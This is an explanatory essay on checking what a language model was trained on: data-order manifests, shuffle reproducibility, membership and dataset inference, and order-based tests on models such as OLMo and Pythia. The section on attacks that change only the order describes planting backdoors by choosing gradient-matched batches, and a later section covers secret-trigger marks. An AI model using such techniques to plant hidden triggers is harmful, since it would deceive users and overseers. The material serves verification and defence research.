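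As with Dolma v1.7, a corpus hash does not show how much of the corpus a model read. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained each model in *Pythia* on about 300 billion tokens. The Pile has 334 billion tokens with their tokeniser, so the models trained on it missed about a tenth of it. They trained a second set of models on a version of the Pile without near-copies, which has 207 billion tokens, so those models read it about one and a half times. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that the second pass repeated documents from the first but not necessarily the same sequences, because the software could cut the documents in different places.

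The shuffle depends on a seed and on the code that uses it. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* adds the seed to the number of the current epoch (one pass through the data) and gives the sum to a random-number generator from NumPy, a standard numerical library. According to NumPy's *Random Generator* page, the generator's output may change between versions. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* guarantees the same numbers only on the same build of the library, in the same environment and on the same machine. Most upgrades probably leave a shuffle unchanged, but the seed alone may not be enough to reproduce it.

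In some software, the order also depends on settings that seem to have little to do with data, such as the batch size and a nominal number of machines. MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.dataset* lists both among the settings that make a run repeatable, separately from the shuffle's algorithm, seed and block size.

Restarts cause further differences. During a run, OLMo-core blocks doubling the batch size after an odd number of batches, because the model would then reread or miss some data. But when a run resumes from a checkpoint with a new batch size, the software divides the number of tokens already read by the new size and rounds down. If someone restarted a run after three batches and doubled the batch size, the model would read the third batch twice.

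### What the manifest has to hold

A complete manifest lets an outsider produce the exact integers in any batch.

| What the manifest records | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Hashes of the token files, in the order the software numbered them | A sequence number leads to the wrong text |
| The tokeniser's hash and the number format of the token files | The reader decodes the files incorrectly |
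| Sequence length, packing method and treatment of document boundaries | Sequences begin in the wrong places |
| Exact mixing weights and number of repeats for each source | The reader draws the wrong sequences |
| The order list and its hash | The reader has to trust a seed to give the same shuffle again |
| The seed, and the versions of the code and libraries that used it | Nobody can check where the list came from |
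| The batch size at every step | The reader assigns sequences to the wrong steps |
| Restarts, skipped or repeated batches, and the last step | The list includes data that the model never read, or omits repeats |
| Sequences that the loss ignored | The reader assumes that the model learned from them |
| The step at which the developer saved each checkpoint | The reader compares a checkpoint with the wrong data |

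The number format is easy to overlook. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a guide to reading Ai2's data with other training software, warns that the token files end in `.npy` but lack the usual header. A program that skipped the expected header would start every sequence in the wrong place.

The record should also identify sequences left out of the loss, because the model reads them without learning from them. OLMo-core can flag a sequence in which a pattern of up to 13 tokens repeats at least 32 times, so that training can exclude it from the loss, according to *Source code for olmo_core.data.numpy_dataset*.

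OLMo-core already saves part of this record with each checkpoint, including the seed, the epoch, the number of tokens read and a fingerprint of the dataset. The fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash of some settings and the token files' names and sizes, but not their contents, so someone could replace a file with another of the same name and size without changing the fingerprint. It is meant to catch accidents. If the fingerprint has changed when a run resumes, the software stops and warns that the order will probably differ, though the user can override this. MaxText computes a similar fingerprint because a changed setting could otherwise give the resumed run different batches without an error message.

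### Finding the text of one batch

The order file for the first 7-billion-weight OLMo model is a plain list of sequence numbers, each stored in four bytes. The model read 2,048 sequences at each step, and each sequence had 2,048 tokens. The instructions in *OLMo* amount to the following steps, here for batch 3,000, with all counts starting from zero:

1. Multiply 3,000 by 2,048. The batch begins at entry 6,144,000 of the list and ends at entry 6,146,047.
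2. Read those 2,048 entries. They occupy about 8 KB, starting at byte 24,576,000.
3. Find the token file that holds each sequence. If an entry is 5,000,000 and the earlier files hold 4,999,500 sequences, the right one is sequence 500 of the next file.
4. Multiply 500 by 2,048 to get the starting position, token 1,024,000, and read 2,048 tokens from there.
5. Convert the tokens back to text with the tokeniser.

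If the batch size changed during the run, the reader has to add up the sizes of all earlier batches in the first step.

NVIDIA's software needs three lists because it shuffles the documents before cutting them into sequences, then shuffles the sequences. In the documentation's example, sequences have 1,024 tokens and the list of shuffled sequences begins with 4, so the model reads sequence 4 first. A second list shows that this sequence starts 300 tokens into one document and ends 24 tokens into the next. The third list identifies them as documents 5 and 8. Document 5 has 1,300 tokens, so the model reads the last 1,000 tokens of document 5 and then the first 24 of document 8.

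An order list is small compared with the data. Four trillion tokens make about 977 million sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the list takes roughly 3.9 GB at four bytes per entry, while the tokens would take 16 TB at four bytes each. Four bytes are enough to number about 4.3 billion sequences, or more than 17 trillion tokens at this length. Because the list is so small, a developer has no good reason to publish only the seed. Anyone with the list can also count how often each sequence number appears, which shows what the run was supposed to skip or repeat.

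### What open models have published

In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) compared 16 language models and marked the order of the training data as reproducible for six, including two of their own. OpenLLaMA and INCITE, for example, had public training data but no published order.

Pythia has one of the most complete records. All the models in each of its two sets read the same data in the same order, and every model has 154 checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues also released the token files and a script that rebuilds the original data loader, which lets researchers view the contents of any batch. EleutherAI has published ten more shuffles of the Pile in NVIDIA's three-list format. According to EleutherAI's *pile preshuffled seeds*, the lists for each shuffle take up 842 MB, 1.3 GB and 649 MB. At four bytes per entry, the smallest list has room for about 162 million sequences, but a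 standard Pythia run reads only 146 million, so the list alone would not show where such a run stopped.

Even so, one of Pythia's models seems to have the wrong documentation. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fit text better when it came later in training. Their results strongly suggest that `pythia-2.8b-deduped` was trained on the ordinary Pile, not the version without near-copies (p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰). *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* had already left Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model out of its results because the model's checkpoints might not match the published order. Researchers often use the model to study how training works, so some have probably matched its checkpoints to the wrong batches.

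Ai2 published one order file per epoch for the OLMo models. The main 7B model has two because it went through its data more than once. These files may have been enough in principle to reconstruct the training data, but Kuditipudi and colleagues evidently found it useful to ask for help, and they thanked Jiacheng Liu and Pete Walsh, who both worked on the OLMo models.

OLMo-core, Ai2's newer software, saves the order list under a name that includes the seed, the epoch, the number of sequences and a version number for the shuffling code. The version number covers only OLMo-core's own code, not NumPy's. For the full Olmo 3 mix, the list would have about 724 million entries and take up 2.9 GB. It would be useful only with the original token files, because the same numbers could refer to different text in a reconstructed mix. MaxText can also read Olmo 3's token files and work out which sequence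 belongs to a given step, but it uses its own sampler, so it probably wouldn't reproduce Ai2's order.

A formula such as Marin's first one describes a complete shuffle with only three numbers (*a*, *b* and *N*). It doesn't depend on a random-number library, so the shuffle is easier to reproduce than one generated from a seed. But Marin later changed its method, so a reader has to know which method applied to each part of a run.

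Another way to check a list is to run the data loader without training the model. *This data is from 13B-en training*, a note published with the shuffled lists for an English model, explains that this reproduces the order of the data. Running the loader alone takes far less computing than repeating the training. It would show whether the developer's list follows from the stated seed and code, but not whether the training run used that list.

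### Amber's missing chunks

Liu and colleagues kept a coarser record for Amber, a model with 6.7 billion weights. They shuffled 1.26 trillion tokens, divided them into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint after training on each chunk. Each chunk had about 3.5 billion tokens, enough for roughly 760 training steps. An outsider can therefore see which data the model was trained on between two checkpoints.

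During training, four chunks caused the loss to be NaN ("not a number", the result of a failed calculation). The team skipped them and tried them again later, with the same result. To complete the planned number of steps, they trained on the first four chunks a second time. About 14 billion tokens of the published corpus therefore contributed nothing to the final model, and another 14 billion were used twice.

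The manifest has to name skipped and repeated data like this, or a test for omitted documents might make an honest developer look dishonest.

Each of Amber's restarts changed the data order and also reset the optimiser, because the team had not saved its memory of earlier steps. The team suspects that these resets may have caused the NaN losses. Someone who knew the data order but not the restart points would calculate different weights.

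### Several stages and averaged checkpoints

Many models are trained in several stages, each with its own data. CrystalCoder, also by Liu and colleagues, was trained first on half of a general text corpus, then on the other half together with two passes through a code corpus, and then on a smaller selection that was mostly Python and web code. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a short stage on selected data, called midtraining, and another for handling long texts. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) puts midtraining at about 1% of the training budget. The manifest should cover even a stage this small, since models tend to fit the text they were trained on most recently more closely.

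A manifest can cover consecutive stages by joining their lists, as long as it records any changes of settings between them. This doesn't work if training splits into branches. For OLMo 2, Kuditipudi and colleagues found three checkpoints at each of two model sizes, trained on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ai2 averaged the results of two such branches. Neither branch continued from the other, so joining their lists would wrongly describe them as one continuous run.

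The manifest then needs to resemble a family tree. For each branch, it should give the hash of the starting checkpoint, the order list and the hash of the final checkpoint. It should also record whether the optimiser's memory carried over. For each average, it should give the hashes of the checkpoints and the share of each:

θ = ½θ_A + ½θ_B

An outsider with both checkpoints can do this calculation and compare the result with the released weights, allowing for rounding. Few other checks in the process need less computation. If the developer releases only the average, an outsider cannot check either branch separately.

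### Attacks that change only the order

A complete manifest can still describe an order chosen to do harm. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker who controls the order can damage a model without changing any of its training data.

Their explanation starts from the effect of several training steps on the weights:

θ′ = θ − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ + …

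Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, gⱼ is the gradient for batch *j* at the starting weights, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it covers every pair in which batch *k* came before batch *j*. Developers normally shuffle the data at random to stop such effects from building up in one direction.

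The attacker trains a small stand-in model on the same data and sorts examples by how badly the model does on them, for instance from easiest to hardest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, an image classifier normally reached 90.5% accuracy. Reordering whole batches reduced this to 78–80%, and also moving pictures between batches reduced it to roughly random guessing. Reordering batches barely affected a text classifier, but moving texts between batches cut its accuracy from 91% to as low as 57%. In another image test, the effects of a single epoch of attack were still measurable 90 epochs later.

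Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors. They computed the gradient of a batch of poisoned images, then searched the clean data for a batch with a similar gradient. Training on a few such batches taught an image classifier to respond to a trigger that appeared nowhere in its training data. When the attacker could see the model's weights, the trigger worked on 91% of test images in the best case, compared with about 10% for an unattacked model and over 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without access to the weights, the success rate was between 49% and 68%, and a different trigger worked much less well.

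These were small classifiers that mostly read the same data many times, so the results may not apply to a large language model that reads most of its text once. Shumailov and colleagues argue that larger datasets make the backdoor attack more effective, because the attacker has more batches to choose from. But finding the right batches would take far more computation.

The backdoor attack repeats some examples and leaves others out, so counting the entries in an order list might expose it. Counting would miss a sorting attack that uses every example exactly once. An outsider could score the sequences with another model and look for a trend from easy to hard, but would find only the patterns they thought to test for.

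Restricting the developer's choice of order is safer than leaving it free. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. If public code has to produce the whole order from one seed, a developer who tries a million seeds gets about 20 bits of choice, compared with about 28 billion bits for choosing any order of 977 million sequences. Deriving the seed from the documents' hashes, as Choi and colleagues propose, would restrict the choice further.

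Skipping batches gives a developer back some of that freedom. A developer who may drop any of 1,000 batches without explanation has another 1,000 bits of choice. Amber's team had a good reason to skip its four chunks, but a dishonest developer could give the same reason. Developers should publish the skipped data and the checkpoint from just before it, so that a verifier can rerun the steps and check whether the loss really failed.

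## Testing whether given documents were in the training data

A data-order manifest is only the developer's account of a run. An outsider who wants independent evidence can look for traces of particular documents in the weights, which is called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) treated it as a privacy attack in which someone who can query a model tries to decide whether a given record was in its training set. Researchers call texts in the training data members and all others non-members.

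### Three scores

Training lowers a model's loss on the text it reads, so a low loss is the simplest sign of membership. For a text *x* of *T* tokens, it is

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has read them. A second score allows for this by subtracting the loss of a reference model, ideally a similar one that never read the text:

L(x) − L_ref(x)

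Min-K% uses only the tokens that surprised the model most. If *S* is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

−(1/|S|) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over the tokens in *S*

The idea is that a text outside the training data will contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while one in the training data will contain fewer. On all three scores, a lower value suggests that the text was in the training data.

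Suppose two models give these probabilities to a five-token sentence:

| Token | Tested model | Reference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| keeper | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| fed | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| seven | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| otters | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With natural logarithms, the tested model's loss is 3.08 and the reference model's is 3.45, so the reference score, which is the difference between them, is −0.37. With K set to 40, Min-K% averages the losses on the two least likely tokens, "keeper" and "seven", and gives 4.26. Both models might have a loss of only 0.9 on a stock phrase such as "Thank you for your letter". Loss alone would then make the stock phrase look much more like training data than the otter text. The reference score reverses this ranking because the tested model does no better than the reference model on the stock phrase, which gives it a score of 0.

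### Close to guessing on Pythia

The Pythia models are useful for testing these scores because the Pile has a test split that they weren't trained on. Duan, Suri and colleagues (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) tested five scores on models of up to 12 billion weights, using documents from the training split as members and documents from the test split as non-members. They measured success mainly by AUC, the chance that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

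For the largest model and the Pile as a whole, the AUC was 0.513 for loss, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference score. No score had an AUC above 0.6 on any single source except GitHub, where some reached about 0.7.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The models were trained for about one pass over a huge amount of text, which leaves little trace of any one document. Members and non-members also share a lot of wording. On average, about a third of the seven-word runs in unseen Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 77% of those in unseen GitHub text. When the team limited the non-members to those with little overlap, the AUC for loss on biomedical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780 with the same model.

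The scores are also unreliable for near-copies. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks often misclassified close neighbours of a member as members. Duan and colleagues found the opposite problem in language models, where replacing one token of a member with a random one was usually enough to make the test classify it as a non-member.

### Beating the attacks without the model

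Several earlier papers had reported much better results, with AUCs above 0.7. Most of these papers had no test split to use, so they took older texts as members and texts from after the model's cutoff date as non-members. A test could then succeed by detecting a text's date.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared Wikipedia articles from the Pile's validation split with articles written after Pythia's training. Neither group was in Pythia's training data, but Min-K% still distinguished the older articles from the newer ones with an AUC of 0.7, as if the older ones were members.

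*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tried to separate training examples (members) from non-members on eight published benchmarks, using only the texts or captions and not the model. In one of these benchmarks, WikiMIA, members date from before 2017 and non-members from after the start of 2023. A rule that checked the latest date mentioned in each text identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate. A classifier that counted words identified nearly all of them.

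| Benchmark | False-positive rate | Members caught by the best published attack | Members caught without a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last row is weak evidence because the gap is tiny and Das and colleagues had to rebuild that dataset themselves. But it also shows that the attacks achieve little when the two groups are only a month apart.

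A similar check helps explain the GitHub exception. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier that did not use the model had an AUC of 0.79 on a filtered set of GitHub files, compared with 0.81 for the model's loss. Most of the loss score's apparent success therefore came from differences between the member and non-member files. Probably not all of it did, because at a strict threshold the loss score identified 37% of members and the classifier identified none.

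### Training the reference models

These failures could have come from poor scores or from missing traces. The strongest attacks train their own reference models, which few researchers can afford to do for language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025).

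Their attack, LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), uses 128 reference models for each test. Each model trains on a random half of a large collection, so any given text is in the training data of about 64 of them. The attacker records the text's loss under every model, which gives one spread of losses for models that read it and another for models that did not. The score is the ratio of how well the tested model's loss ℓ fits each spread:

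Λ = p(ℓ | read it) / p(ℓ | did not read it)

For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per weight, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 at 85 million weights and 0.553 at 1 billion, with no steady trend in between. Repeating the training text raised the AUC. A small model trained twice on half the text had an AUC of 0.744, against 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. After ten passes, a model with 140 million weights reached 0.797. Many verdicts on individual texts changed with the random seed that set the order of the batches.

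In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used the developer Ai2's recipe to rerun the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B. They selected 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and replaced some of the original text with one document from each pair, chosen at random. Ai2 had already released a run with the same seed and otherwise identical data, so the team could compare two models that differed in little besides the inserted documents.

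The table covers documents that the model was trained on exactly once. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model was trained on a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (best score tried) | 0.566 | Not given |
| The checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
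| A run on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The test had an AUC of 0.767, but at a 1% false-positive rate it identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised that to 8.8%. If one in 500 of the documents being tested were in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged by the unadjusted test would be false positives.

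Results varied by type of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the unadjusted test caught 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Detection again rose sharply with repetition. The test caught about 41% of papers inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

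These results all come from one small model and the final stage of its pretraining. Models train on most of their data much earlier, and Banaei and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training on the 4 trillion tokens that came before this stage.

### Why the false-positive rate has to be known

To turn a score into an accusation, someone has to say how often the same test would accuse an innocent developer. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership inference cannot supply this number. For a model *f*, a document *x* and a test statistic *T*, the false-positive rate is

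FPR = Pr[T(f, x) falls in the rejection region | f was trained without x]

The probability is taken over repeated training runs that leave out *x*. For a commercial model, people outside the company can't estimate this probability, because they don't know the rest of the training data and the runs would cost too much.

The usual shortcut is to run the test on other documents that the model cannot have read and count the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. Suppose that half of the models trained without *x* have a low loss on it by chance, while all of them have a high loss on every other unread document. The test then raises no false alarms on the other documents, but it wrongly flags *x* for half of these models.

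A published corpus and recipe remove part of this objection, because an outsider could in principle retrain without the document, as Banaei's team did for one stage. But retraining a large model in full would cost about as much as training the original. The comparison would also be valid only if the rest of the published corpus is genuine, which is part of what the outsider is trying to find out.

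There is a cheaper way to get a known rate, which is to make the choice of document random. Suppose an author picks one of 1,000 random strings, hides it in a web page, and later ranks all 1,000 by a model's loss. If the model never read the page, the chosen string is no different from the other 999, and its chance of landing in the top ten is at most 1%. In general, for *N* equally likely candidates and a cutoff at rank *k*,

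FPR ≤ k/N

No retraining is necessary, because for any fixed model at most *k* of the candidates can rank in the top *k*. The proof requires that the author choose the string at random and that publishing it not affect anything else in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and Wikipedia articles about the books, but not on the books themselves, would still assign a much higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne.

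### Comparing with text held back from the same source

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of documents, so it can combine many weak signals. The method of Maini and colleagues needs a suspect set and, from the same source, a held-out set that the model cannot have been trained on.

1. Split both sets into two halves, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in the A halves.
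3. Fit a linear model that uses those scores to tell suspect texts from held-out ones. This gives the most weight to whichever scores work for that kind of text.
4. Apply the fitted model to the B halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members on average.

The last step uses a fresh half so that chance patterns fitted by the linear model don't count as evidence. On a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, 1,000 texts were enough to tell training data from validation data for all 20 parts of the Pile that the team tested, with p-values below 0.1. When they compared validation texts with other validation texts, the p-values stayed above 0.1. The 0.1 threshold is lenient, allowing one false alarm in ten, but many of the true detections had p-values below 10⁻³⁰.

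The method depends on the two sets being alike. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts as the held-out set. Zhang and colleagues reply that drafts differ from the final version in quality and completeness, and that other websites may quote the final version. In the experiment on OLMo 2, training on some arXiv papers also made other arXiv papers easier for the model to predict, and this shift was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. When the team compared 13 arXiv papers outside the training data with StackExchange posts, this mismatch made the test wrongly identify the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

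Newer versions of dataset inference, such as *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025), use only a model's output text, without its probabilities. They are most useful for models available only through a paid service, since anyone with the weights can compute every probability.

### Testing for a remembered order

If the examples in a test set have no natural order, a model that has never read the file should have no reason to prefer the published order to any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a test on this. They join the examples in the published order, compute how likely the model finds the result, and repeat this for *m* random shuffles. The p-value is

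p = (1 + number of shuffles that the model finds likelier) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. To get lower p-values without much more computation, the team also cut the file into about 50 pieces, compared the published order of each piece with the average of its shuffles, and combined the differences in a t-test.

The method was tried on a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens with ten test sets deliberately mixed in. It reliably detected test sets that appeared ten or more times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It found little sign of widespread contamination in four public models.

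*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports a very different result from the same kind of test, which flagged all but one of the 7-billion-weight models tried, at a significance level of 0.001. Some of these detections may be real, but one of the flagged datasets, XQuAD, groups questions about the same paragraph together. Any competent model might assign a higher probability to that order without having been trained on the file, so the test's guarantee would not hold. Shuffling a test set at random before publishing it avoids this problem.

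The order test misses contamination if a file of test questions enters the corpus as thousands of separate documents and the training software shuffles them, because shuffling destroys their original order.

### Random strings and hidden marks

Random strings allow the most statistically sound test of these designs, but long ones are easy to filter out, and a model may not memorise one that appears only once in its training data. A watermark spreads the signal over ordinary text. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then rewrites the text to favour the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to favour green words. According to Zhang and colleagues, a test can detect this preference with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

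Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, marked less text, under 0.005% of the tokens. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and then searched for short texts whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair. Training on these texts therefore teaches the model to give the secret response to the secret prompt, though neither appears in the corpus. The backdoors planted through data order, described in the previous section, also rely on matching gradients.

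To check a model, the publisher enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model not trained on the marked data would match each one with probability 20/49,136, or about 0.0004. The number of matches would then follow a binomial distribution. With 20 secret tokens in all, the probability of three or more matches would be less than one in ten million.

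For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. A Min-K% test on 1,000 ordinary training texts gave 0.025, which is much weaker evidence. The marks made no significant difference to the model's scores on standard benchmarks.

However, the marks are easy to remove, because the crafted texts read as gibberish and an off-the-shelf quality filter rejected every one of them. The publisher also has to insert the marks before releasing the data and to know which tokeniser the developer will use. The largest model was trained on only 10 billion tokens, so 0.005% was at most 500,000 tokens. The same share of the Olmo 3 mix would be nearly 300 million tokens of gibberish. A roughly fixed number of marks might be enough for any size of dataset, as with some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not test this.

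Getting a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage is also convincing evidence, as Zhang and colleagues accept, because a model that was not trained on the passage would have almost no chance of producing it. But few documents can be extracted this way. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the texts that their attack had most confidently identified as training data. Among the texts that really were in the training data, they estimated that the easiest would take 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

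### Replies to the impossibility argument

Some researchers have responded to Zhang and colleagues by changing what the test guarantees. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that returns a set of suspected members and limits the expected share of non-members in it, but guarantees nothing about any single document. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proposes a similar test, calibrated on documents known to be non-members.

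This is a reasonable guarantee, but the original objection still applies, because the known non-members must still resemble the candidates. The method can also identify very few members. Banaei and colleagues applied this kind of control to their own data, with well-matched non-members and a nearly perfect reference model. The noise-adjusted score identified only about 54 of 4,832 members when half of the candidates were members, and essentially none when 5% or fewer were.

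Their experiment better answers the demand for a proper comparison. They tossed a coin before training and showed that a fairly small collection can then give strong evidence. But they controlled the training run. An outsider who starts after the weights are published can't toss the coin and has to find a comparison that is already random.

### Using the tests on a published corpus

A copyright plaintiff wants to show that a model was trained on a text, but someone checking a published corpus more often wants to know whether a text the developer listed was left out of training. For the second purpose, a weak signal suggests that the text was left out, so the test is useful only if it would almost certainly have detected the text had the model been trained on it.

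A large corpus makes this practical because it provides plenty of documents to test. The formula that gives 13 pairs for an 80% chance of detection gives about 32 pairs for a 99% chance with the best reference model, or about 220 with an earlier checkpoint. Documents from early in pretraining may need many more pairs, but scoring 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each with a model of 7 billion weights should take a single modern GPU less than an hour.

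Finding comparable documents that the model did not read is harder. The Pile has validation and test splits, but Das and colleagues point out that Dolma and several other open corpora have none. Documents that the Olmo 3 team dropped from its pool would be a poor substitute, because many were dropped for low quality. If a run stopped early and its data order was random, the outsider can use the sequences scheduled after the last step. These are a fair sample of the corpus, as long as the outsider removes any that repeat text from earlier in the run.

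Future publishers could hold back a random 0.1% of each source and release it separately. They would have to commit to the full collection first and then use a public random number to choose the split. Otherwise a dishonest developer could put easily predicted documents in the "training" part and difficult ones in the held-out part, and the test would find a difference even if the model had been trained on neither.

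Suppose a developer lists a large set of safety documents that the model never read. An outsider compares 1,000 of them with held-out documents from the same source and finds no difference. If the same test clearly detects other listed sources with similar text, this suggests that the model didn't read the safety documents. The test could reveal the omission of a whole source, but partial omissions are harder to detect. If the model read a random half of the safety documents, the average effect would be half as large, and detecting any effect would take about four times as many documents. To show that half were missing, the outsider would also need to know how large the effect would have been if the model had read them all. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) stops working if the model read fewer than half of the suspect documents.

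A positive result does not establish that the model read the exact published version, because it might come from near-copies or from other text on the same subject. According to *What Really is a Member?* (2025), an outsider who plants suitable text on the web can also make a membership test fail on documents that an honest developer did use, or succeed on ones the developer did not use. Similarly, an apparent match to a personal record may belong to someone else with the same details (*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, 2025).

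None of these tests can show that the model was trained on nothing beyond the published data, because the checker has to guess what was secretly added and obtain the text. A careful checker could do this for well-known benchmarks, but not for private documents or a few hundred pages written to plant a backdoor. Even if the checker tested the right document, a negative result would be weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. The best test on OLMo 2, which used the noise-adjusted score with a separate threshold for each source, missed about 69% of the documents that the model had been trained on once, at a 1% false-positive rate.

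## Testing weights against the published order

The tests in the previous section need documents that resemble the training data but that the model was never trained on, and an outsider often can't find any. With a published training order, an outsider can instead compare text from early in the training run with text from late in the run. If the developer shuffled the corpus, the two sets of text are alike on average, so any difference in how well the model predicts them, beyond chance, must come from the training run.

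In October 2025, Kuditipudi and colleagues used this to build a test for tracing copied models. In their example, a developer, Alice, suspects that Bob's product is a modified copy of her model, so she checks whether Bob's model reflects the order of her training data. An outsider can run the same calculation on Alice's released weights and published order to check her own claims.

### Why a model predicts later text slightly better

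When a model trains on a passage, its loss on that passage falls sharply, then slowly rises as the model trains on other text. Potts (2026) shows this with OLMo 2 7B in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*. The model's loss on inserted text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175 steps. Without the insertion, it stayed near 2.74.

Some of the improvement in a model's loss on a batch lasts for most of a training run. Potts, who co-wrote the paper on the test, also compared the losses on five batches from one run. At step 80,000, the loss was lowest on the batch from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was highest on the batch from step 100,000, which the model had not trained on yet. A model trained on a different sequence of batches showed no such pattern. Kuditipudi and colleagues call the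 effect palimpsestic memorisation, after parchments on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

Biderman and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the Pythia models and missed it. They counted the passages that the models could reproduce word for word, and found them spread evenly through training. Potts thinks this standard was too strict to show the effect, because a model can become slightly more likely to produce a passage without being able to reproduce it word for word. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* used likelihoods instead and found that memorisation did depend on the order of the data, and that it was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states as a known fact that data used later in training has more influence on a model.

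### From scores to a correlation

The test has five steps:

1. Pick sequences at random from the published order, and note when the model is supposed to have read each one.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each sequence under the tested model.
3. Subtract its log-likelihood under a reference model that was not trained in this order.
4. Rank the sequences by score and by training position, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
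5. Shuffle the positions many times, and see how often a shuffled order gives a correlation at least as high.

The score in step 3 is the reference score from the previous section with its sign reversed, so a higher value now suggests that the model was trained on the text more recently.

Step 4 uses Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* sequences without ties, where *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of sequence *i*, it is

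ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five sequences:

| Training step | Score | Rank by step | Rank by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| 40,000 | −0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| 70,000 | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 |
| 130,000 | 0.04 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8. Five sequences have 120 possible orders, and 8 of them give a correlation of 0.8 or more. The p-value is therefore 8/120, or about 0.07.

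Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a great many sequences. Instead of actually shuffling them, Kuditipudi and colleagues convert the correlation into a t statistic, whose distribution under random shuffling is known:

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

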